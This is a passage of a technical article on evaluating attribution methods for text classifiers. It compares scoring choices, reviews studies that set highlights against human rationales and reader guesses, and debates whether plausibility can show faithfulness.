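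One option is to keep as many tokens as the annotator marked in each text. This makes precision and recall equal, but it uses information that isn't available for a new text. Another is to keep the average number of tokens in the dataset's human rationales, as DeYoung and colleagues do in their deletion tests. If that average is three, a text with only one marked word cannot score above 0.5, even if the method ranks that word first. A third option is to keep every token with a positive attribution score. This avoids a fixed number and gives 0.75 on the toy sentence, but it only works for methods whose scores have a meaningful sign.

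Average precision at k is a compromise that considers the order of the top k tokens and ignores the rest. Manzhos and colleagues divide by the smaller of k and R. With k = 3, the signed ranking scores 0.56 and the random floor is 0.24. Some definitions always divide by k. A method that ranked "superb" first would then score only 0.33 for the annotator who marked only that word.

### Which label to explain

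A method can explain either the official label or the label the classifier predicted, which are the same when the classifier is right. The example sentence scores 2.6, so if the toy classifier needed a score above 3 to answer "positive", it would label the sentence negative. The attributions for "positive" would stay the same, and those for "negative" would be their opposites. The ranking for "negative" would start with "thin" and end with "superb", with the words of the rationale in fifth, seventh and ninth place.

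| Ranking | Human rationale | Token F1, top three | Span F1, top three | Average precision | Random floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed, for "positive" | acting is superb | 0.67 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Signed, for "negative" | acting is superb | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Absolute, for either label | acting is superb | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Signed, for "positive" | superb | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.31 |

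The same classifier and method can therefore score 0.76 or 0.27 depending on the label. The absolute ranking gets 0.67 either way, because reversing the signs of the scores doesn't change their size. This makes absolute scores look more stable on wrong predictions, but only because they don't show which label a word supports.

Atanasova and colleagues explain the official label for every test text, including those the classifier got wrong. Human rationales justify the same label, so the comparison tests whether the model gives any weight to the evidence people would use. But a developer investigating an error wants to know what led to the actual prediction. Dhaini and colleagues show a misclassified sentence, "A masterpiece of how not to make a movie". If the classifier called it positive because of "masterpiece", highlighting that word would reveal the cause of the error but would probably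 agree poorly with the reasons people give for calling the sentence negative.

Leaving out wrong predictions removes this conflict but changes which texts are scored. On film reviews, Atanasova and colleagues' BERT had a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 0.86, and their BiLSTM had 0.57. Scoring only correct predictions would drop many more reviews for the BiLSTM, so the two networks' highlights would be scored on different texts. Using only the texts that both networks classify correctly would make the comparison fair, but those texts would probably be easier. Reporting right and wrong predictions separately keeps all the texts.

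### Punctuation and word pieces

DeYoung and colleagues split their texts into tokens with spaCy, a text-processing library that separates punctuation from words. Suppose the toy sentence ends with a full stop that nobody marked. If a method ranks the full stop last, average precision stays at 0.76. The longer text lowers the floor from 0.49 to 0.45, which raises the corrected score from 0.52 to 0.56. If the method ranks the full stop second, average precision drops to 0.67. Removing punctuation before the comparison avoids both effects but would hide a classifier's reliance on exclamation marks.

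Splitting words into pieces can also change the score. If "superb" becomes two pieces with scores of 1.5 and 1, and both count as marked, the marked tokens rank first, second, fourth and sixth. Average precision rises from 0.76 to 0.85, although neither the classifier's behaviour nor the annotation has changed. The floor also rises, to 0.53, but the corrected score still increases from 0.52 to 0.69. Combining the pieces into words before ranking prevents a long or rare word from counting more than once.

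Researchers also have to remove the special tokens that BERT adds at the start and end of a text, since no annotator could have marked them. Words beyond BERT's length limit have no attribution score. Dropping these words from the human rationale gives the method a higher score than counting them as missed, and the difference can be large for Zaidan's long reviews.

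## Which attribution methods agree best with people?

No attribution method has agreed best with people in every comparison. Gradient methods often agree best when the classifier is BERT, and LIME often does poorly, but the ranking changes with the texts, the network and the measure. It can also depend on how researchers consult people. Some compare highlights with words that annotators marked beforehand, while others show readers only the highlighted words and ask them to guess the label.

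### Comparisons with marked words

In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues compared six attribution methods on tweets, the sentence pairs of e-SNLI and Zaidan's film reviews. On each dataset they trained BERT, a BiLSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words. They trained each network five times from different random starting points and averaged the scores. For the three gradient methods, they used both the L2 norm and the mean to turn a token's gradient vector into one score, which made nine variants in all. The table gives the mean average precision of every variant except the L2 version of the plain gradient, which scored almost the same as the mean version.

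| Method | BERT, tweets | BERT, e-SNLI | BERT, film reviews | CNN, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, L2 norm | 0.774 | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.726 | 0.615 | 0.189 | 0.815 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.725 | 0.614 | 0.187 | 0.816 |
| LIME | 0.745 | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.737 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.716 | 0.511 | 0.168 | 0.789 |
| Occlusion | 0.710 | 0.537 | 0.091 | 0.760 |
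| Gradient × input, mean | 0.620 | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.736 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.589 | 0.340 | 0.109 | 0.501 |
| Random scores | 0.573 | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |

With BERT, gradient times input with the L2 norm agreed best with people on all three datasets. Its lead over LIME was small on tweets and much larger on e-SNLI. The three methods that remove words, LIME, occlusion and Shapley value sampling, ranked differently on each dataset. LIME was the best of them on tweets and the worst on e-SNLI, so the choice between LIME and occlusion depends on the dataset tested. Shapley value sampling was the best of the three on film reviews.

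The choice between taking a vector's norm and taking its mean mattered more than the choice between most methods. Using the mean instead of the norm cut the tweet score of gradient times input from 0.774 to 0.620, while the best and worst removal methods were only 0.035 apart. However, using the mean did not lower the plain gradient's score. This would make sense if the software took the absolute values of the plain gradient's components before averaging them, because positive and negative components could then not cancel.

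In Atanasova and colleagues' results on tweets, the CNN agreed with people more than BERT did on six of the nine variants and tied on a seventh. Its best agreement score was 0.816, against 0.774 for BERT, although it was the less accurate classifier (macro F1 of 0.73 against 0.78). This contradicts their statement that the CNN and the BiLSTM always had lower agreement scores than BERT, which they take as a sign that better classifiers agree more with people. On e-SNLI, too, the BiLSTM classified slightly better than the CNN but had a lower best agreement score (0.511 against 0.600).

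One possible reason for the CNN's result is that it keeps only the strongest match for each word pattern it has learned, so it may depend more on single charged phrases. Annotators also tend to mark these phrases in positive or negative tweets. The CNN did not have this advantage on the long film reviews, where its best method, LIME, scored 0.125, not far above the random score of 0.079.

### Harder sentences and stricter annotations

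In *On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations*, El Zini, Mansour and colleagues (2022) asked whether the result depends on how hard a sentence is to interpret. Ten data scientists aged 21 to 26 marked the words that carried the sentiment in 1,973 sentences from film reviews. They also rated how difficult those words were to find, from 1 to 3, or gave a 4 if a reader needed outside knowledge. One sentence rated 4 was "not even the hanson brothers can save it", in which they marked no words.

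More than one person marked each sentence, so El Zini and colleagues could use either all the marked words, an average of 3.1 per sentence, or only the words that the annotators had in common, an average of 0.9. In 934 sentences the annotators had no word in common. The share of such sentences rises with difficulty, from 41% at level 1 to 58% at level 2 and 69% at level 3. A method that agrees less with people on hard sentences may therefore be no worse at explaining them, since people also agree less with each other there.

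They compared LIME and SHAP (a family of methods that estimate Shapley values) with a third method, anchors. An anchor is a set of words that is enough to determine the prediction. If those words stay, the classifier should give the same label when random words of the same part of speech replace the others. In the toy sentence, "superb" would be an anchor for "positive" if the label stayed the same after nearly all such replacements.

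Anchors agreed best with the annotators for all eight classifiers in the study, five of them transformers, with both the union and the common words. The scores for anchors also varied the most. Difficulty had no significant effect on agreement across all classifiers and methods together, but El Zini and colleagues report that it reduced agreement for the CNN and another convolutional model. The classifier that agreed best with people depended on the attribution method. It was XLNet (a transformer) with anchors, the CNN with LIME, and RoBERTa with SHAP.

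Some of their measures favour anchors by design. Weighted recall, for example, is the average score that a method gives across all the human-marked words. Anchors have a confidence close to 1, while LIME's scores are often below 0.3. If both methods find the same two marked words, anchors get a weighted recall of about 1, and LIME with scores of 0.3 and 0.2 gets 0.25. The advantage of anchors on the unweighted measures is better evidence that they agree more with people.

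El Zini and colleagues then gave each classifier only the words that a method had selected. Accuracy was 88% to 94% with LIME's words, 74% to 89% with SHAP's and 55% to 82% with those from anchors, the method that agreed best with people. The anchors method searches for words that settle the prediction when other words fill in the rest of the text. Here the classifiers received only a few isolated words after training on full reviews, which could explain the low accuracy.

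### Newer comparisons

Later studies name still other methods as the closest to human rationales. The table lists them with the earlier ones.

| Date | Study | Texts | Methods compared | Closest to human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Atanasova and colleagues, with BERT | Tweets, e-SNLI, Zaidan's film reviews | Gradient methods, LIME, Shapley value sampling, occlusion | Gradient × input, L2 norm |
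| 2022 | El Zini and colleagues | Sentences from film reviews | Anchors, LIME, SHAP | Anchors |
| 2024 | Jahromi and colleagues | IMDB | SIDU-TXT, Grad-CAM, LIME | SIDU-TXT |
| May 2025 | Dhaini and colleagues | Zaidan's film reviews | Eight, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients | SHAP |
| January 2026 | *LIME-LLM* | SST-2, HateXplain, CoLA | LIME-LLM, LLiMe, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients | LIME-LLM or integrated gradients, depending on the measure |
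| August 2026 | *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* | HateXplain | Attention, gradient methods, LIME | Attention |

Two of the winning methods were introduced by the same papers that tested them. *SIDU-TXT* (Jahromi, Muddamsetty and colleagues, 2024) adapts a method for explaining image classifiers, and the adapted version beat LIME and Grad-CAM, which also comes from image classification. *LIME-LLM* (2026) presents a version of LIME that tests the classifier on fluent rewordings instead of sentences with words removed. Researchers know their own method best and may set it up more carefully than the alternatives, so other researchers need to confirm these results.

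In *LIME-LLM*, the ranking of methods also depends on the measure. On SST-2, LIME-LLM had a ROC-AUC of 0.681, ahead of integrated gradients at 0.665. The paper reports a 34% improvement over ordinary LIME, which puts LIME at about 0.51, where 0.5 is chance. But integrated gradients had a higher area under the precision-recall curve than the methods that reword the text. According to *LIME-LLM*, this is because integrated gradients tends to pick out single words such as "bad", which often match short human rationales exactly, while rewording changes whole phrases and so gives some credit to an important word's neighbours. ROC-AUC penalises this less because it compares every marked word with every unmarked one, while the precision-recall curve depends heavily on the highest-ranked words.

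*Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection* (2026) found that attention had the highest token F1 on *HateXplain*, at 0.60, with integrated gradients second. The ranking changed with the dataset and with the rule for turning scores into highlights. The paper is about aligning models with human rationales during training, which would favour attention if the training acted on the attention weights.

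Newer studies don't always use human-written rationales. *Learning to Explain* (2026) proposes a way to learn token scores from a transformer's attention patterns and evaluates it on SST-2, *HateXplain* and CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A language model generated the rationales for SST-2 and CoLA, so a good score on these two datasets partly measures agreement with a language model. Two people checked 195 of the SST-2 rationales and 51 of the CoLA rationales. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.84 for SST-2 and 0.64 for CoLA.

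None of these studies exactly repeated another, but some tested similar methods on the same texts. At least three used Zaidan's film reviews. In *ERASER* (2019), attention did better than gradients and LIME, while Atanasova and colleagues (2020) ranked gradient times input first and Dhaini and colleagues (2025) ranked SHAP first. On e-SNLI, LIME clearly beat gradients in *ERASER*, but in the 2020 study the plain gradient scored 0.614 with BERT and LIME scored 0.465. LIME's poor results on full film reviews were more consistent. It did little better than random in *ERASER*, and in 2020 it was well behind the best gradient methods with BERT.

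### Guessing the label from the highlight

Researchers can also show people only the top-ranked words of a text and ask them to guess its label, which doesn't require collecting rationales. If people guess correctly, the words were informative to them, even if no annotator would have marked those words.

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, a different paper from the 2026 one of that name, used this test on a method called L2X. L2X trains one network to select k words from each text, and a second network to predict the classifier's label from those words alone. The two networks learn together to maximise

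E[log q(Y | x_S)],

where x_S stands for the selected words, Y for the classifier's label and q for the probability that the second network gives to that label. The average runs over many texts. The first network thus learns to choose words that make the label easy to guess.

Chen and colleagues used L2X to select ten words per review for a CNN with 90% accuracy on IMDB reviews. Crowdworkers saw only those words, with neighbouring words kept together, and judged the sentiment of 500 reviews. Their judgment matched the classifier's label for 84.4% of reviews. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study's figure of 83.3% for people who read the full reviews. The classifier gave the same label for over 90% of reviews when it saw only the ten words. When L2X selected one sentence instead of ten words, for a different network, people matched the label for 77.4% of reviews.

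Ten words can apparently be enough to convey a review's sentiment. But the paper gives a human score only for L2X, so we can't tell whether people would have done as well with words from LIME or a gradient method. L2X also has an advantage here because it trains on nearly the same guessing task, with a network guessing instead of crowdworkers.

*An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-Class Model Interpretation* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar test of three methods. Thirty university students judged 50 IMDB reviews from ten words of each. The classifier had labelled all 50 correctly. The students' accuracy, excluding reviews they called neutral or undecidable, was 90.1% with AIM (the researchers' own method), 84.1% with LIME and 83.0% with L2X.

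LIME scores slightly higher than L2X, but only because neutral answers don't count. Students couldn't decide in 19.2% of cases with LIME's words, 12.2% with L2X's and 8.4% with AIM's. If we count those cases as failures, the scores become roughly 83% for AIM, 73% for L2X and 68% for LIME. This second calculation seems fairer, because a highlight full of neutral words is not much use to a reader.

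*Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared seven methods on BERT. The test set was 100 film reviews from IMDB and 100 news items from AG News, which covers four topics. BERT had classified all of them correctly. For each text and method, crowdworkers saw the 5, 10, 20, 30 or 40 highest-ranked words, with dots in place of the rest, and either chose a label or answered "I don't know". Five workers judged each display, and no worker saw the same text twice. A method's overall score is its average accuracy, weighted towards the shorter, harder displays.

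| Method | IMDB, 5 words | IMDB, overall | AG News, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 74 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| Plain gradient | 75 | 79.5 | 72.9 |
| Attention, all layers | 66 | 78.5 | 76.9 |
| Attention, last layer | 53 | 66.9 | 72.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 52 | 53.5 | 68.1 |
| Gradient × input | 46 | 52.1 | 71.5 |
| Random words | 25 | 42.9 | 64.1 |
| LIME | 30 | 39.0 | 62.9 |

Integrated gradients scored highest on both datasets. With only 100 texts, each percentage has a margin of error of several points, so its lead over the plain gradient on IMDB may be due to chance. The gap between the first three methods and the last four is far too large to be due to chance. On AG News the differences are smaller, and even random words scored 64.1, probably because many ordinary words in a sports report reveal its topic.

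LIME did slightly worse than random words on both datasets, but this may be due more to the settings than to LIME itself. Lu and colleagues used the software's default settings throughout, and LIME needs many masked texts to give stable scores on a long review. On film reviews, its top 40 words overlapped with those of each of the other methods by only 28% to 30%, while a random choice would give 20% to 27% in a review of 150 to 200 words. Vo and colleagues tuned the settings of the methods they compared, which may be one reason LIME did much better with their students.

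Showing readers more words did not always help them guess a text's label. Lu and colleagues say a text "flips" if readers guess correctly from fewer words but wrongly from more. With integrated gradients, 28 of the 100 film reviews flipped at least once. Readers recognised one negative review from 5 or 10 words but not from 20, perhaps because the longer display included "well". The number of words shown can therefore affect a method's score in this kind of test too.

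They repeated the experiment with texts that BERT had misclassified, and readers' accuracy dropped for every method. With the top five words from integrated gradients, readers identified the correct label of only 21 of 100 film reviews. The highlights may not be at fault, since the words that misled BERT may also mislead readers. Counting how often readers guessed BERT's wrong label would distinguish highlights that show these misleading words from useless ones.

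### Rating the highlighted words

In a guessing test, people see a word as either present or absent. Real displays often use shades of colour to show how important each word was, and readers' judgements of importance don't always match the shades. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from English reviews with words in different shades of red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. The colours were random, so any pattern in the ratings that colour didn't explain had to come from the text or the reader.

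Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that treats a rating as a sum of separate curves, one for each property of the word or sentence, and adjusts for differences between participants. Colour had by far the strongest effect. But longer words also got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, as did words with a strongly positive or negative meaning. Words in long sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose over the course of the experiment.

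Some comments from participants show why. One gave a full stop a 3, despite its red colour, because they couldn't see why it would matter. They were partly rating what would have been important to them. If a display gave "superb" and "but" the same shade in the toy sentence, readers would probably think "superb" had mattered more, since it is longer and more strongly charged.

Schuff and colleagues ran two more studies. One used German sentences, a fact-checking task and 25 participants. The other used real scores from integrated gradients on English reviews. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. Sentence length affected them in the two studies with random colours but not in the one with integrated gradients. Charged words had a significant effect in the first study but not in the one with integrated gradients, and the German study didn't test for it. Showing the scores as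 bars instead of colours removed the influence of word length.

These studies matter for any ranking of attribution methods based on readers' ratings of highlights, although they didn't rank methods themselves. A method that favours long words could get better ratings than an equally accurate one that favours short words, even if both use the same colours.

### Whether the rankings match

An attribution method can score differently depending on whether its highlights are compared with the words annotators marked or shown to readers who guess the label. In the toy sentence, "acting is" overlaps more with the human rationale than "superb" does, but only "superb" would let a reader guess the label. Annotators also often overlook evidence in long reviews, and highlighting that evidence can still help readers guess the label.

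No study in either group put the same highlights through both tests, so the comparison is rough. Lu and colleagues compare their film review results with those from *ERASER*, which has scores for attention, gradients, LIME and random words. In both sets of results, attention and gradients scored well above LIME and random words. The order within each pair differed between the two sets. Attention came first in *ERASER* and the plain gradient came first among Lu's readers, though only one point separated them in the guessing test. LIME and random words were also close together in both sets. Lu and colleagues label both sets "IMDB", although *ERASER* used Zaidan's longer reviews and a different network.

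The rankings therefore broadly match for these few methods, but less well for gradient times input. In 2020, Atanasova and colleagues found that it ranked first with BERT when they used the L2 norm to turn gradient vectors into scores, and near the bottom when they used the mean. Lu's readers did poorly with it on film reviews. Lu and colleagues don't say how they turned the vectors into scores, so the two groups may have tested different versions of the method.

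Lu and colleagues also compared their ranking with automated tests and found only partial agreement. A test that removes the top-ranked words and retrains the model ranked integrated gradients first, then the plain gradient, then gradient times input, as the readers did. But LIME, which came last with the readers, came first in two tests that remove or keep the top-ranked words without retraining. Those two results come from other researchers' experiments, which may have used better settings for LIME. If settings don't explain the difference, LIME found words that mattered to the classifier but told a reader little about the label.

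## Can agreement with people show that an explanation is faithful?

LIME agreed poorly with annotators and readers on long film reviews. LIME may have misreported which words the classifiers relied on, or the classifiers may have relied on words that mean little to a person. A low agreement score could have either cause, because agreement depends both on whether the model uses the words people would use and on whether the method reports the model's words correctly.

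Suppose the toy sentence ends with "7/10", and the annotator has marked "acting is superb". The table shows the possible highlights and whether each one matches the annotation.

| | The method reports what the model used | The method does not |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses "superb" | "superb": match | "plot": mismatch, or "superb" regardless of the model: match |
| The model uses "7/10" | "7/10": mismatch | "plot": mismatch, or "superb" regardless of the model: match |

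A match can occur in three of the four cells, and a mismatch can also occur in three. Dembinsky and colleagues present a simpler version for images. In their version, a heat map looks plausible if the model and the method are both right or both wrong, and implausible if only one is right. A person who judges the heat map by how plausible it looks reaches the correct conclusion in only one of the four cases, when both are right.

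Sundararajan and colleagues faced this problem in 2017. One test of an attribution method for images measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box people have drawn around the object. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also marked the leaf, which may have helped the network recognise the butterfly. They could think of no experiment that separated errors in the model from errors in the attribution method, so they argued from mathematical axioms instead. *Neural Network Attributions* (2019) calls the source of such errors non-identifiable, meaning that the observations alone cannot determine it.

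### A word list that beats a faithful method

Imagine a sentiment classifier that uses the words people mark on 80% of texts and something else, such as a rating, on the other 20%. A faithful attribution method gives a plausible highlight on 90% of the texts where the classifier uses the human-marked words. It misses some because, for instance, the annotator marked only one of two redundant adjectives. On the remaining texts its highlights look plausible 10% of the time. Overall, it looks plausible on

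0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74,

or 74% of texts.

The competing method uses a list of charged words such as "superb" and "dreadful". It highlights any listed words that appear in the text, without running the classifier. If its highlights look plausible on 95% of texts, it ranks 21 points ahead on plausibility. The next table shows the results for 1,000 texts, assuming that the list's highlights look plausible equally often whatever the classifier uses.

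| Highlight | Classifier uses human-marked words (800 texts) | Classifier uses something else (200 texts) |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful method, plausible | 720 | 20 |
| Faithful method, implausible | 80 | 180 |
| Word list, plausible | 760 | 190 |
| Word list, implausible | 40 | 10 |

A developer who is looking for shortcuts needs to find the 200 texts in the last column. The faithful method gives odd-looking highlights for 180 of them and for 80 other texts, so 69% of its odd highlights come from the texts the developer needs. The word list gives odd highlights for only 10 of the 200. These make up 20% of its odd highlights, the same as the 200 texts' share of the whole collection, so the developer learns nothing about the classifier from the word list's odd highlights.

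More generally, let u be the share of texts on which the model uses human-marked words. Let a be the share of those texts on which a method's highlights look plausible, and b the same share for the other texts. Then

plausibility score = u · a + (1 − u) · b.

A faithful method should have a high a and a low b, but raising b also raises the score. Real attribution methods use the model, so most would fall between the two invented ones. A method that tends to highlight charged words might have an a of 0.95 and a b of 0.6. Its score would be 0.88, higher than the faithful method's, even though its highlights would look fine on 120 of the 200 texts the developer needs to find.

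The word list is invented, but similar cases exist. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) describes a finding by Adebayo and colleagues that heat maps for image classifiers can look very similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without access to the classifier. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that an explanation can score well against human annotations simply by focusing on the centre of a picture. On text, even explanations of Atanasova and colleagues' untrained BiLSTM agreed with human annotations better than random scores did on e-SNLI.

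*A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) explains why agreement with people doesn't show that an explanation is faithful. Human annotations record prior knowledge that is independent of the model, so they stay the same when the classifier changes. Only the highlight can contain information about the classifier, and comparing it with the annotations doesn't test whether it does.

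Researchers still use such comparisons widely. According to *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023), 68 of the 181 papers in Nauta and colleagues' review that measured the quality of a new explanation method used plausibility, making it the most common of the review's twelve criteria.

### Keeping people out of the test

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgments of an explanation's quality, because anyone who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation wouldn't need one. For the same reason, people cannot write correct explanations to compare a method's output against. The argument doesn't rule out experiments in which researchers plant a cue in the training data.

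They also exclude labels provided by people. An attribution method should explain wrong predictions as well as right ones, and human labels bring in assumptions about what the model should have done.

Jacovi and Goldberg also do not accept better decisions by users as evidence of faithfulness. Their imaginary heat map, which marks random punctuation whenever the model is wrong, helps users because plausible highlights coincide with correct predictions. They point out that even a weak correlation between the two is enough to help. Suppose a classifier with two labels is right on 80 of 100 texts. The highlights look odd on 4 of the 80 correct predictions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, for reasons unrelated to how the classifier reached its predictions. A user who reverses the label whenever the highlights look odd loses 4 correct answers and gains 10, for a total of 86.

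Forward simulation might seem to avoid this problem. In this task, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's answer. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024) consider this a very direct measurement of faithfulness, because people need a faithful explanation to predict the model accurately. Their study uses a network that detects when students are "gaming" a tutoring program. Participants see a grid of coded features and the patterns the network has learned, so they can hardly guess its answer from common sense.

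Forward simulation is much weaker evidence of faithfulness on polarised tasks such as sentiment classification than in Pinto and Paquette's study. If the word list highlights "superb", a reader will predict that the classifier's answer is "positive", and an accurate classifier will usually give that answer. The reader's success then shows only that both can recognise a positive review.

Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will always differ from it on some inputs. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is, since it might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions.

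Researchers who test faithfulness without human judgments still have to choose a measure. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that any two of three common measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that researchers must justify their choice of measure by the explanation's purpose.

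### A model that often doesn't need the question

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, give an example of researchers arguing from plausibility. An earlier paper compared several attribution methods on the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a restaurant review site. It presented its own method as the best because only that method marked "favorite" as positive and "used to be" as negative. A person reads the phrase this way, but the classifier may not. If the classifier reacted only to "favorite", a heat map that also marked "used to be" as negative would be wrong, even though it looks more sensible.

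To show that models and people can rely on different evidence, Ju and colleagues trained BERT on RACE, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions about reading passages. The model answered 65.7% of the questions correctly. They then replaced the questions with empty text, without retraining the model. It still chose its original answer in 64.0% of cases. This share was 68.4% where the original answer was correct and 55.4% where it was wrong. In most of the unchanged cases, the probability the model gave to that answer fell by less than 0.1.

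People usually need the question to choose an answer, so they would mark it as evidence. A faithful highlight for this model might leave the question out and score poorly as a result.

The experiment shows that the model often didn't need the question, but the model may still use the question when it is there and rely on the passage and the answers when it isn't. Similarly, a sentiment classifier may use "superb" but manage without it if "brilliant" is also present. The answers can also reveal what the question is about. In the example that Ju and colleagues print, the options are "suspicious", "positive", "enthusiastic" and "indifferent", so a person could guess that the question is about somebody's attitude.

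Still, the result supports their conclusion that disagreement with human annotations is not enough to reject an attribution. It doesn't show how often models and people differ on sentiment, where a few emotionally charged words may determine the answer for both.

### Plausibility as an incentive

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to plausibility on ethical grounds. People explain things for many reasons, such as to teach, assign blame or persuade. Someone who receives a model's prediction wants to understand how the model reached it, not to be persuaded that it is right. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore see plausibility as an incentive of the explainer rather than a property of the explanation. A developer who trains a system to give plausible explanations pursues a goal that the user doesn't share.

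The conflict is most serious when the prediction is wrong. In their "Iran" example, the highlight on "disappointed" makes the error look like an innocent mistake about a common word. They compare such a highlight to a lie and conclude that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue. The comparison applies even if the model has no intentions, because training a system to imitate human rationales can be enough to produce the misleading highlight. Developers who choose that training can foresee the risk.

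*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* argues that choosing methods for their plausibility makes "misleading explanations" more common, using the term for plausible explanations of wrong predictions. It cites an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani with 47 law students, in which explanations that hid a model's use of unfair features increased the students' trust in its bail decisions.

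### When agreement does count

The simplest defence of plausibility is that people have to understand an explanation before they can use it. Pinto and Paquette argue that a useful explanation must be both faithful and intelligible, and that it can't be intelligible without being plausible. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) makes the stronger claim that plausibility is necessary for every purpose of explanation.

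Faithfulness alone is not enough. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that in a system with a separate selector and predictor, the selector could encode the label in the position of the highlight, for instance by marking the beginning of the text for "positive" and the end for "negative". The highlight would show exactly what the predictor received, but a reader looking at the words would miss the signal. To test whether such signals exist, they trained another classifier on only the positions of the highlighted words. For one system, it predicted the decisions on IMDB reviews with 69% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The positions therefore carried information about the label, though this doesn't prove that the predictor used them.

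However, people can understand an explanation without finding it plausible. A reader who thinks the classifier should have used the prose can still understand a highlight on "7/10". Pinto and Paquette themselves say that a faithful but implausible explanation indicates a problem with the model, and a developer has to understand the explanation to draw that conclusion. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, argue more convincingly that plausibility is important but not indispensable.

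This defence works if researchers establish faithfulness first and then use plausibility to choose among explanations that are about equally faithful. Suppose a classifier relies equally on "superb" and an obscure technical term, and the display has room for one word. Showing "superb" helps the reader more, and it misleads nobody as long as the display doesn't present it as the only reason.

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* suggests another limited use for plausibility. Researchers could favour methods whose explanations look plausible when the prediction is right and implausible when it is wrong, which would help users decide when to rely on the model. But Jacovi and Goldberg's heat map of random words and punctuation would do extremely well on this test. The proposal therefore needs separate evidence of faithfulness, and the paper states that it assumes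 the explanations are satisfactorily faithful.

A second defence applies to methods that have no access to human rationales, such as those based on deletion or gradients. Ju and colleagues concede that when such a method picks the words people marked, the agreement can be seen as coming from the model. Agreement far above chance over a whole dataset at least shows that the scores are not pure noise.

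How much a plausible highlight reveals about the model depends on the ratio of a to b. For the invented faithful method, the ratio is 0.9 to 0.1, so a plausible highlight is nine times as likely when the classifier uses human-marked words as when it doesn't. Seeing one raises the probability that the classifier used those words from 80% to 97%. The probability rises only to 86% for the method that leans towards charged words, and it stays at 80% for the word list.

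The defence therefore needs evidence that the agreement comes from what the classifier learned rather than from a bias towards long words or certain positions in the text. A plausibility score cannot provide this evidence because it combines a and b into one number. To separate them, researchers need texts for which they already know what the model uses. The defence also fails for systems trained on human rationales, and it is weak for language models that state their own reasons, because these models have learned from large amounts of human writing.

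Finally, a large mismatch with the human-marked words is worth investigating when the texts are easy and the classifier is accurate. In a sentence like "The acting is superb", few other words could reveal the label. If we have good reason to think that a classifier uses the human-marked words on 95% of such sentences, then with the same a and b as before, a faithful method should look plausible on 86% of them. A method that reaches only 30% could be faithful only if the classifier used those words on a quarter of the sentences. Either the classifier uses the human-marked words far less often than expected or the method is unfaithful, and a developer would want to know about either problem.

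High accuracy alone does not justify assuming the 95%, because the classifier that changed its answer when a program replaced "7/10" with "4/10" was also highly accurate. High accuracy on texts without ratings, names or other likely shortcuts would be more convincing. The human rationales also have to be reliable. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating one reference explanation as definitive when several are valid. This is less of a problem for a sentence with one charged word than for a long review.

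Even then, the mismatch doesn't show whether the model or the method is responsible. A small gap between two methods isn't enough reason to suspect either. LIME's results on long reviews were nearly random, so a sensible first check would be to rerun it with many more masked texts. If the highlights changed a lot, LIME's settings would be at least part of the problem.

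## What do tests that do not rely on human judgment show?

A developer who doubts a highlight can delete the highlighted words and run the classifier again. If the prediction barely changes, those words probably mattered little, however sensible they look. Researchers have also tested attribution methods on classifiers whose behaviour they control: untrained networks, networks trained on random labels, and networks trained to rely on a planted cue.

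### Deleting the highlight, or everything else

Carton and colleagues' tests of human rationales used adapted versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. DeYoung and colleagues define these two deletion tests more simply. If x is the text, r the highlight and p the probability that the classifier gives to its original prediction, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r),

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r).

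As before, comprehensiveness should be high, but here sufficiency should be low, because it measures how much confidence the classifier loses when only the highlighted words remain. Either value can be negative, which means the classifier became more confident.

The toy classifier gives the sentence "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" a 0.93 probability of being positive. The table shows the results for four different highlights.

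| Highlight | Probability after deleting it | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only the highlight | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.05 |
| superb, but, acting (top three Shapley values) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.96 | −0.03 |
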